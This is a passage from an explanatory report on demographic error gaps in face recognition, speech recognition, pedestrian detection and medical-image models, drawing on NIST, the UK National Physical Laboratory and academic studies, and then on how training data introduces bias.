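According to NIST, the two kinds of error have different causes. False non-matches depend heavily on photography, including the exposure problems described in the previous section and cameras not adjusted for very tall or short people. False matches occur even in excellent photographs, when an algorithm gives systematically higher scores to pairs of different people from one group, as in the example of A and B. NIST names under-representation in the training data as one possible reason for the higher scores.

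In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* (2020), the Security Industry Association, a trade body, replied that the ratios in the 2019 study exaggerated the problem. It accepted that false match rates for people from East Africa could be 100 times the baseline, but pointed out that nearly all the rates were still below 1%, except for people from Somalia. On American police photographs, only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group defined by sex or race. In one example the association took from NIST, the rate was 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women.

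Either of those rates may be acceptable for unlocking a phone, but they are not small for a search. At the same threshold, if comparisons are independent and the gallery holds 1,000 people from the same group as the person sought, 22% of searches for a Black man who is not in the gallery would return a false match, as would 63% of searches for a Black woman who is not in it. An operator could raise the threshold, but would then miss more true matches.

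More recent NIST data show how much algorithms still vary. NIST ran searches against a gallery of nearly 350,000 people in eight groups, divided by sex and four regions of birth. In examples NIST singled out in December 2025, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women, and the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high. With another algorithm, the rate was no more than three times that of Eastern European women.

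The make-up of the gallery accounts for part of these gaps. It contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had more chances to find a lookalike. Dividing by the ratio of these numbers reduces the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold. The same correction increases the gap for West African women from 19-fold to about 50-fold, since the gallery held only 10,675 of them. These corrections are rough, because the number of photographs per person varied, but they suggest that the gallery may affect the order of the groups in such a table as much as the algorithm does.

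In verification, the widest reported gap is larger still. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that the top-performing system of March 2025 had a false match rate 358 times as high among women over 65 from West Africa as among men from Eastern Europe between 35 and 50, a figure it credits to the Federation of American Scientists. These appear to be the extremes of the 50 groups into which NIST divides people by region, age and sex, so the ratio between them is bound to exceed the ratio between, say, all women and all men. NIST sets a strict threshold for this test, with an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. If all 50 groups contributed equally to that average, the worst group's rate could be at most 0.15%.

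Vendors now compete on fairness as well as accuracy. IDEMIA, a French company, has done so since at least 2022, when Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reported its near-identical false match rates across groups. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's search test. It said it had cut identification errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 submission, and placed itself in the "top tier" for fairness in false positives.

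Top face recognition algorithms now differ little in overall accuracy, but differences between demographic groups remain. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, described narrowing gaps between algorithms in the August results. A month later Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, found that differences between groups persisted in verification. An algorithm with high overall accuracy can still have a large gap in false matches between groups, and the same leaderboard can include one algorithm with a threefold gap and another with a 200-fold gap. A buyer who cares about false matches therefore has to look up the figures for the particular algorithm.

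### Sony's benchmark and the effect of hair

NIST's error rates show which groups suffer more errors, but they rarely show which feature of the photographs is responsible. In November 2025 Alice Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI published a benchmark meant to help identify the cause, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants gave consent, were paid and can withdraw their images, whereas researchers built many earlier collections from web pictures without asking the people in them. Participants also reported details about themselves, such as pronouns and ancestry, and the images have detailed notes on features such as pose, lighting and hair.

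Some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, which Xiang and colleagues traced to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. This is more useful to a developer than knowing only that accuracy differs between men and women, because the developer can change the hair and see whether the result changes. The benchmark also revealed a different kind of harm in a model that answers questions about pictures. The model sometimes gave demeaning stereotypes when asked a neutral question about a person's occupation, and did so more often for some ancestries and pronouns than for others.

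FHIBE is too small to replace NIST's tests of rare errors. Its 1,981 people form just under two million pairs, so an algorithm with a false match rate of 3 in 100,000 would produce about 59 false matches. That is too few to compare dozens of groups reliably.

### The British police database

The clearest evidence about police software comes from Britain. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) explains that every police force can search about 19 million photographs taken in custody, and that police carry out around 25,000 searches a month. Most searches start from an image of an unknown suspect, such as a frame from a security camera. The software is an algorithm made by Cognitec.

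The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes an independent test of that algorithm by the laboratory, which is Britain's national measurement institute. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, who came from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The gallery contained about 180,000 custody photographs, split equally among six groups defined by sex and ethnicity. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

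With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, leaving almost no room for a gap between groups. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even when the person is not in the gallery. A threshold removes the weaker candidates, but a large gap between groups appears when one is used.

| Group | Wrong candidate at 0.70 | At 0.75 | At 0.80 | At 0.85 | Right person found at 0.90 |
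|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 99.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

The first four columns of figures give the share of searches for an absent person that returned at least one wrong candidate. At a threshold of 0.90, no group had any such searches. As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the ratio of the rate for Black women to that for white women grows from about 5 to 12 and then to roughly 100, even though both rates fall. The made-up example of A and B shows the same pattern. The ratio of 100 is imprecise because the rate for white women is close to zero and only 60 Black women took part. The rate for Black women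 at 0.80 is probably between 5% and 15%, which is still far above the rate for white women. At the same threshold, the rate was 0.1% for people over 41 and between 2.2% and 5.2% in the younger age groups.

At 0.90, the inequality shifts to missed matches. The algorithm found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. A missed match may benefit a guilty suspect, but it is a disadvantage when police are trying to identify a missing or dead person.

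The Home Office does not give the threshold that police use, but it says that at that threshold the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, the overall hit rate was 99.0% at 0.80 and 99.5% at 0.75, so the police threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower. The gaps between groups in wrong candidates are largest in absolute terms in that range. The Home Office's statement that the bias appears "in a limited set of circumstances" therefore sounds more reassuring than it should.

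Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Stricter thresholds are designed to reduce the number of candidates, and they remove some right ones along with the wrong ones.

The National Physical Laboratory points out that a wrong candidate puts people already in the database at risk. It calculated who the wrong candidates would be if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and white men 29%. If police searched equally often for all six groups, the shares would be 37% and 4%. The laboratory concluded that whom police search for can matter more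 than bias in the algorithm. This is fair, but the algorithm still skews the result, since Black women account for only about 1% of those arrests and white men for 69%. The evenly balanced gallery also raises Black women's share, because it contains far more of them than a real police database would.

Police decisions about whom to scan need a separate check, because better matching would not remove differences in who is scanned. South Wales Police scanned the faces of 271 people with officers' smartphones in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report. Of those scanned, 24% were from ethnic minorities, compared with 11% of people arrested in the area and 7% of its population.

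Cognitec responded that the police were using an old version of its software. The laboratory had tested version 5.5, and the company told Biometric Update that later upgrades had greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). By then, the Home Office had bought a replacement from IDEMIA and planned to begin operational tests in early 2026.

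The replacement did far better on the same photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a range of thresholds, from 3052 to 3981 on IDEMIA's scale, at which the algorithm made no errors of either kind for any group. Gaps between groups returned outside that range. At a much stricter threshold of 7727, the algorithm found the right person in 95.3% of searches for Black men and 90.2% for Black women.

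A perfect score in this test does not guarantee equal treatment in practice. If Black women accounted for about 590 of the searches for absent people, in line with their share of the volunteers, their true error rate could be as high as about 0.5% even though the test found no errors. The police gallery is also about 100 times as large as the test gallery, and images from security cameras are often much worse than the volunteers' photographs.

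Small numbers also make an earlier result hard to interpret. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) had tested NEC's NeoFace for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Computer Weekly reported that at a threshold of 0.6 there was no statistically significant difference between groups, and about one person in 6,000 would be falsely matched against a watchlist of 10,000 faces. At lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, there were significantly more false positives for Black people, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. When false matches are so rare, a test with a few hundred volunteers will seldom find a significant gap, even if one exists. In the Cognitec test at 0.85, for example, the wrong candidates were all for Black or Asian volunteers, yet the variation was too small to be statistically significant.

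### From a possible match to an arrest

A false match can put an innocent person in a cell only if police act on it. British guidance treats a match as intelligence, which officers must support with other evidence before they act. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, found that this safeguard was unreliable. Some investigators did not know the rule, and others made too few further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. In a small number of cases, police trusted a match too much and acted inappropriately.

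The inspectors also confirmed that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some users had searched with blurred images or images that contained several faces, and forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which exposed more people to false matches. CaraComp reports that forces ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. Gaps in police records make it hard to find out how often those matches were correct.

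By March 2026, at least nine wrongful arrests after face recognition errors had been documented in the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when she spent 11 hours in detention for a carjacking after the software wrongly suggested her. The police could have corrected the error by watching surveillance footage, which showed that the suspect was not pregnant. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes a similar failure in Florida, where officers treated candidates from a search as probable cause for an arrest.

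Nine cases cannot give an error rate for any group without a count of how many searches American police carried out. But they show why a second look at the face is a weak check. A search picks out the people in a gallery who most resemble the suspect, so an officer or witness comparing the faces is likely to see a resemblance even when the match is wrong. Evidence that does not depend on appearance, such as where the person was at the time of the crime, gives much better protection.

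## Which groups do speech, pedestrian-detection and medical-image systems serve worse?

The largest public tests of face recognition cover millions of photographs. Tests of other recognition systems usually include far fewer people, so a reported gap may be due as much to the test as to the system. Some of the widest gaps are unrelated to skin colour.

### Speech recognition

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text. Testers compare its output with a human transcript and count the words it replaced (substitutions, $S$), left out (deletions, $D$) and added (insertions, $I$). With $N$ for the number of words in the human transcript,

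$$\text{word error rate}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

If someone says "she put the kettle on" and the software writes "she put a kettle", it has made one substitution and one deletion in five words, an error rate of 40%. The rate can exceed 100%, because each word the software adds also counts as an error and it can add any number of them.

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested the speech-recognition products that Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft sold at the time. They used 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. It was highest for Black men, at 41%. The error rate exceeded 50%, a level that could make a transcript useless, for 23% of the Black speakers' recordings and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

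Speech recognisers of that period had two main parts. An acoustic model, trained on recordings, identified the speech sounds, and a language model, trained on text, estimated which words were likely to come next. Koenecke and colleagues examined both parts to look for the fault.

The researchers could not inspect the companies' language models, so they used three public ones and measured perplexity, roughly the number of words a model treats as plausible at each step. For GPT-2, perplexity was 45 on the Black speakers' words and 55 on the white speakers', so the Black speakers' words were easier to predict. Some phrases typical of African American Vernacular English were much harder to predict, such as "he a pastor", which had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". But the Black speakers used fewer different words, which probably outweighed the effect of these phrases.

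The researchers then picked out 206 identical short phrases spoken by both Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age. Error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers (for Microsoft's product, the most accurate, 13% against 7%). This suggests that the gap comes from the acoustic models. Koenecke and colleagues think these models had learned from too few recordings of Black speakers. They are probably right, but this could not be confirmed because the companies' training data were not public.

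Dialect seems to matter more than race. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few features of the dialect, and their median error rate of 20% was close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. But region and recording quality may explain part of the gap, because all the white speakers lived in California, all the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States, and one set of interviews came from cassette tapes.

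The technology has changed a great deal since then, but Black speakers still fare worst. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine openly available models on two collections of English speech. Meta's Fair-Speech lists the speakers' ethnicity, and Common Voice lists their accent. The table gives word error rates for four of the models.

| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Indian accent | Canadian accent |
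|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 41.6% | 26.3% | 25.2% | 11.8% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 19.0% | 3.6% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 4.6% |

All nine models made more errors on Black speakers than on speakers from any other ethnic group. The Qwen model had the lowest error rate for Black speakers, but that rate was still three times its rate for white speakers. For Wav2Vec2, an older model, the error rate for Black speakers was only 1.6 times the rate for white speakers, but it was above 40%.

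The newest speech recognisers use a large language model to write out the text. Ginjala and colleagues found no sign that this widened the gap between groups, even though such models learn mostly from standard written English. However, the models they compared also differ in their training data, which could hide an effect.

OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had particular trouble with Indian accents. Its error rate on them was 19.0%, compared with 17.6% for a much smaller Whisper model, and about half of its errors were words that nobody had said. It turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens", and sometimes repeated a phrase over and over. The invented phrases are harder for a reader to notice than the repetition because they are fluent.

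Raw error rates can mislead, as they did on Fair-Speech. The error rate for men was about twice that for women, and it was higher for people aged 31 to 45 than for other adults, although voices change little in middle age. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, point out that a far larger share of the men than of the women in the collection were Black. When they compared only groups that matched on every other recorded trait, the general gaps for age and gender disappeared, but the gap for Black speakers remained.

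The cause of that gap is unsettled. Ginjala and colleagues say that everyone in Fair-Speech read the same sentences, which would rule out differences in wording. Herron and colleagues describe the recordings as unscripted spoken commands. If Herron and colleagues are right, differences in wording as well as pronunciation may contribute to the gap.

Accent also affects commercial voice assistants. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports a test of two models that listen to a question and answer aloud. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of comprehension questions correctly when the voice had a General American accent and 88.1% when it had a Mandarin accent. The second model's score fell from 94.6% to 89.8%. Both models gave nearly twice as many wrong answers with the Mandarin accent.

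### Children and people with speech impairments

Studies disagree about whether speech recognisers work worse for women or for older adults, but agree that they work worse for children. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) cites one collection with a word error rate of 12% for adults and 18% for children aged three to five. In recordings from American homes, the rate was 30% to 37% for adults and 21% to 111% for children, with the youngest at the upper end. The problem also occurs in Arabic, where the best Whisper model in *Arabic Little STT* (2025) had an error rate of 66% on children's speech.

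Speech recognition works less well for children because they pronounce words less consistently than adults and most training recordings come from adults. Larger models help, but only partly. *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* (2025) found that increasing model size reliably improved results only up to about a billion adjustable weights.

Speech recognisers often omit sounds from children's speech. In *Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech* (2026), a model trained only on adult speech dropped 17.7% of the speech sounds, and the problem was worse for children with speech impairments. A speech therapist could not use such a transcript, because they could not tell whether the child or the software had missed a sound.

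*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tested systems on adults with dysarthria, in which poor muscle control makes speech unclear, and found that every system made more errors as severity increased. The leading commercial products may be good enough for people with mild dysarthria. But the test left out single-word commands, which may be the main way people with severe dysarthria use voice assistants. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) similarly found higher error rates for children with more severe symptoms of autism.

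### Pedestrian detection

A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person it finds in a street image. Testers compare this box with one that a human drew, and measure the overlap as

$$\text{intersection over union}=\frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one box}}$$

If the detector's box is the right size but a quarter of its width too far to the left, the overlap is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. That counts as a detection under the usual threshold of 0.5, but as a miss under a strict threshold of 0.75.

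The measured gap between skin tones depends heavily on this threshold. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) ran eight detectors on images from BDD100K, a collection of American street scenes. They measured average precision, which falls when a detector misses people or draws boxes where nobody is present. With the strict threshold, the average score was 67.1% for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 55.9% for darker-skinned ones. With the usual threshold, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors found both groups about equally well but placed boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people.

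Even the strict result is uncertain. The test images contained only 100 darker-skinned pedestrians, and Wilson and colleagues calculated that the score for that group could be off by as much as 17 percentage points. All eight detectors showed the gap, but they were all tested on the same 100 people. The pattern also appeared in the larger set of training images, which supports the finding.

The training images showed about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned pedestrians. When Wilson and colleagues retrained one detector with triple the usual weight on errors for darker-skinned pedestrians, the strict scores rose for both groups and the gap narrowed from 6.3 to 5.1 points. The smaller group's low weight in training therefore seems to explain only part of the gap.

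A much larger study by Li, Chen and colleagues, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), appeared to confirm the problem. They tested eight detectors on 8,311 images and reported that the detectors missed 38.6% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 31.1% of light-skinned ones. King's College London publicised the study in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023).

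Nearly all of that 7.5-point gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of about 30 points. The other six had an average gap of 0.2 points. YOLOX and RetinaNet both missed exactly 38.78% of dark-skinned pedestrians, which suggests an error in processing the images. In the final version, which Li and colleagues renamed *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the overall gap is 0.44 points and disadvantages light-skinned people.

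Li and colleagues' final result agrees with what Wilson and colleagues found at the usual threshold, which Li and colleagues also used. But the two studies are not independent, because Li and colleagues took their skin-tone labels from the same BDD100K images that Wilson and colleagues used. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) still lists the older claim, that detectors miss pedestrians with darker skin more often, among the findings of earlier research.

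The finding on children is much stronger. In the first version of the paper, detectors missed an average of 46.6% of children and 26.9% of adults, and the gap is still about 20 percentage points in the final version. Every detector did worse on children, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection. The images show only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults, but the gap is large enough to be clear even with so few children. It also persisted when Li and colleagues removed up to 80% of the adults from the test.

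Pedestrian detectors probably do worse on children mainly because children fill less of the image, and detectors tend to miss small objects. To a camera, a 1.2-metre child at 40 metres looks as tall as a 1.8-metre adult at 60 metres. If a detector needs a person to reach a certain height in the image, the car has to get a third closer to detect the child than the adult.

Pedestrian detectors miss more adults and children at night. In the first version of the study by Li and colleagues, the average miss rate rose from 21.7% by day to 41.9% at night for adults, and from 43.8% to 68.5% for children. Detectors missed men and women equally often by day, but at night the miss rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for women. There is no good evidence on skin tone at night, although that is when one would most expect a gap. Li and colleagues first reported that the skin-tone gap increased at night,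 but the increase came from the same two outlying detectors. Wilson and colleagues found better results for darker-skinned people at night, but their night data included only 15 darker-skinned people.

These studies tested detectors that researchers use, not cars on the road, and manufacturers keep their own software secret. Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, argued in Government Technology's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?* that commercial systems probably have the same biases because they usually build on the same open-source software. That is plausible, but manufacturers also train on their own data. Many driverless cars also carry radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and their cameras take a series of images of each pedestrian. Missing a pedestrian in one image therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a collision.

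### Skin disease and other medical images

Some dermatology software estimates from a photograph how likely a mole or rash is to be cancer. In 2022 Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested such software on Diverse Dermatology Images, a collection in which laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed each diagnosis. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the software performed worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases. Further training (fine-tuning) on suitable images reduced the gap.

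The fine-tuning result suggests that a shortage of examples caused much of the problem. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* reports that dark skin is scarce in the public archives used to train most of these models. But the diverse collection is small, and a model that does well on it may still do poorly at another hospital. In a 2019 competition, the best algorithm's average accuracy across diagnoses fell from 82.0% on familiar kinds of images to 58.8% on a set closer to everyday practice.

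*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, found that models had an AUROC 0.07 lower for darker skin than for lighter skin. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. With darker skin, the models therefore put about seven more of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order.

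Medical-image systems can also do worse on light skin. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* describes an algorithm that was trained mainly on East Asian patients and did poorly on white Americans. This is consistent with models working worst on patients unlike those in their training data, although the two groups may also have differed in their diseases and in the cameras used. Testers often cannot check for such gaps because images lack labels for skin type. In one survey of image collections, only 2.1% of the images had one.

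According to the systematic review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, studies have repeatedly found that models reading chest X-rays miss disease more often in some groups, even though X-rays do not show skin colour. In foundation models, which learn from very large and varied collections of data before developers adapt them to particular tasks, the gaps can be larger for people with a combination of traits, such as Black women. Likely causes include wrong diagnoses in the training labels and differences between hospitals.

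### How the cases compare

A 20-point gap in missed pedestrians and a 0.07 gap in AUROC are on different scales, so the three technologies cannot sensibly be ranked by unfairness. The quality of the evidence is easier to compare. The evidence is strongest for children, whose disadvantage appears in speech recognition in several languages and with every pedestrian detector in the largest study. The gap for Black American speakers has appeared in tests of five commercial products and nine newer models, but researchers have not yet established how much of it comes from pronunciation. The evidence for a skin-tone gap in pedestrian detection is much weaker, because both main studies used the same image collection.

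The remedies also differ. Training on more images of dark skin has improved dermatology software, and training on more recordings of children would probably help speech recognisers. More photographs of children may help pedestrian detectors, but a distant child occupies very few pixels, so the car may also need a sharper camera or another sensor.

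## How does bias enter through the training data?

Training on more images of dark skin improved dermatology software because such images had been scarce, but collecting more data would not fix many other faults in training data. A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but if the examples are systematically wrong, it only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, therefore consider extra data useful when a group is under-represented, but not when the measurements are flawed or when accurate records reflect an unequal society.

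### Too few examples of a group

A group with few training examples has little influence on the average loss, and those examples provide little evidence about the group's distinctive features. An engineer can correct the first problem by giving the examples extra weight, but weighting ten faces more heavily adds no information about how other faces in the group look.

The pictures used to train object-recognition software come largely from richer countries. Kirat and colleagues cite evidence that the software is worse at recognising objects in lower-income households.

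Web text is also skewed towards the United States. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a public collection of 365 million English web pages that developers have used to train language models. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of a random sample of these pages. For every 10,000 pages hosted there, about 340 were hosted in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. The true imbalance may be smaller, because many websites use servers abroad.

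More data can fix this kind of bias if it comes from the underrepresented group. Ten times as many pages in the same proportions would leave Nigerian writers with the same tiny share of the training data.

### Accurate records of an unequal past

A model can learn to discriminate from records that are accurate and complete. If an employer turned down qualified women for years, its files correctly show who got the jobs, but a model trained on those files to predict who gets a job will turn down women too.

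The usual example is a recruiting tool that Amazon began building in 2014. Dastin (2018) describes it in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters story that relies on five anonymous sources. Amazon built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, which learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from ten years of CVs, mostly from men. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

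Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but the models could still have picked up other proxies for gender. The tool also recommended unqualified people and gave almost random results. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

The story does not establish that Amazon had discriminated against women in the past, and a mostly male pile of CVs does not by itself explain the penalty. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply and the company hires 10% of each. The word "women's" would not help predict who gets hired, so nothing in the data would lead a model to mark it down. If the company had hired women at a lower rate, the word would help predict rejection, and the model could learn to penalize it.

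The penalty could also arise if the builders rewarded resemblance to past CVs, because words rare in those CVs would lower the score. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman favours this explanation and considers it almost certain that such a tool will reproduce the existing workforce. Dastin does not report exactly what the models learned to predict, so either explanation is possible.

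Text can also pass on old attitudes. Dodge and colleagues tested a model trained on C4 with 294,000 questions that compared ethnic groups, such as which of two women was a bad driver. Its answers favoured Jewish people and disfavoured Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". Dodge and colleagues do not claim that this correlation shows the text caused the answers. The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles, so choosing different sources might help where adding more of the same text would not.

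### Labels that measure groups differently

Tools such as COMPAS predict rearrest because nobody has a complete record of the crimes people commit. The two are related by

$$\text{crimes}=\frac{\text{arrests}}{\text{arrest rate}}$$

where the arrest rate is the share of crimes that lead to an arrest. Suppose two equally large groups each commit 100 drug offences, and police make an arrest for 10% of them in one group and 20% in the other. The records show 10 arrests in the first group and 20 in the second. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate the second group as twice as risky.

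*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) estimates the size of this effect for four risk tools in current use. The researchers calculated scores for people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, and compared Black and white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest histories. Black people's scores were higher by 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's full range. The researchers then used national surveys on crime victims and drug use to estimate how many offences had not led to an arrest. They distributed these offences among the people in the records and matched people again, this time on estimated offending. The gap grew to between 4.5% and 11.0% of the range.

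The second set of figures depends on simulated offences and on national arrest rates that may not hold in one Texas county. It is therefore better evidence that matching on arrests hides a gap than of the gap's exact size.

The distortion also depends on the type of crime. According to *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest especially for drug and traffic offences, which police actively look for. For violent crime, the racial make-up of offenders is roughly the same in victims' reports as in arrest data. Tools that predict violent rearrest are therefore probably less distorted, but even when group totals match, rearrest may track reoffending better in some groups than in others.

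A test cannot reveal this kind of bias if its labels are also arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use this point against the common argument that making risk tools fairer makes them less accurate. If the measure of error is biased, a fall in measured accuracy may not be a real loss of accuracy. They are right, but they also acknowledge that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, which makes it very hard to confirm that a fairer tool predicts crime better.

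Arrest records can be a misleading measure of crime, just as health costs can be a misleading measure of illness. Collecting more arrest records would not correct the bias, but using another source, such as surveys of victims, might.

### Annotators who misread a group

Hate-speech classifiers learn from posts that human annotators have labelled as hateful or harmless. The annotators may not know how a community uses its own words. Dodge and colleagues give the example of a reclaimed slur, which is less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. An annotator who sees only the text may not know who wrote it.

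The best-known case concerns African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente et al., 2025) cites research on how prejudice leads people to label it as toxic disproportionately often. Classifiers then reproduce the annotators' stereotypes, according to work by Maarten Sap and others cited in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026).

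Suppose annotators wrongly label 10% of harmless posts in one dialect as hateful, but only 2% of other harmless posts. A classifier that copies their labels perfectly will have false positive rates of 10% and 2%. But it will appear to make no mistakes when tested against labels from the same annotators.

Hiring more annotators with similar backgrounds averages out individual mistakes but not a misreading they share. Annotators from the community that uses the language should understand it better, though they may disagree about what is harmful. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of African American English rate web texts. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.62 on whether a native speaker had written a text, but −0.02 on whether the text reinforced a stereotype.

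### Features that predict less well for one group

A feature may track an outcome closely in one group and only loosely in another. Oxygen-based scores for sleep apnoea may be an example, since they showed no link with later cardiovascular events or death in Black participants. Data from more patients would let a model estimate a weak relationship more precisely but would not make it stronger. Scoring by the heart's response would add information that the oxygen scores lack.

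Sometimes a feature is equally informative in two groups, but the same value means something different in each. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski use "aggregation bias" to mean the error that results from using one model for both groups.

Suppose a test gives scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 in two groups, A and B. Illness begins above 50 in A and above 40 in B. The model knows only the score and may set one threshold, $t$, above which it classifies everyone as ill. If $t$ is between 40 and 50, healthy people in A who score between $t$ and 50 are false positives, and ill people in B who score between 40 and $t$ are false negatives. With $p$ for the share of the data that comes from A, the total error rate in per cent is

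$$p\,(50-t)+(1-p)\,(t-40)$$

| Threshold | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total with 90% from A | Total with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 0% | 9% | 5% |
| 45 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 50 | 0% | 10% | 1% | 5% |

With 90% of the data from group A, the total error is lowest at a threshold of 50. At that threshold, the model makes no errors in group A and misclassifies 10% of group B. All of these errors are missed illnesses, so the model misses one in six of the ill people in B. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would lead to the same threshold.

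With equal numbers from each group, every threshold from 40 to 50 gives a total error rate of 5%. Training could produce any of these thresholds, so balanced data do not guarantee equal error rates. A builder could choose 45, but this only moves half the errors from B to A. If B supplied more than half of the data, the best threshold would be 40 and all the errors would fall on A.

The errors disappear only if the model gets information that separates the groups, such as group membership or another measurement that explains why illness begins at a lower score in B. The model can then apply a threshold of 50 to A and 40 to B. More data from B then helps, because the model has to find B's threshold. With ten people from B, neighbouring scores are about nine points apart on average, so the model can place the threshold only roughly, whereas with 1,000 people they are about a tenth of a point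 apart.

### Decisions that shape the next data

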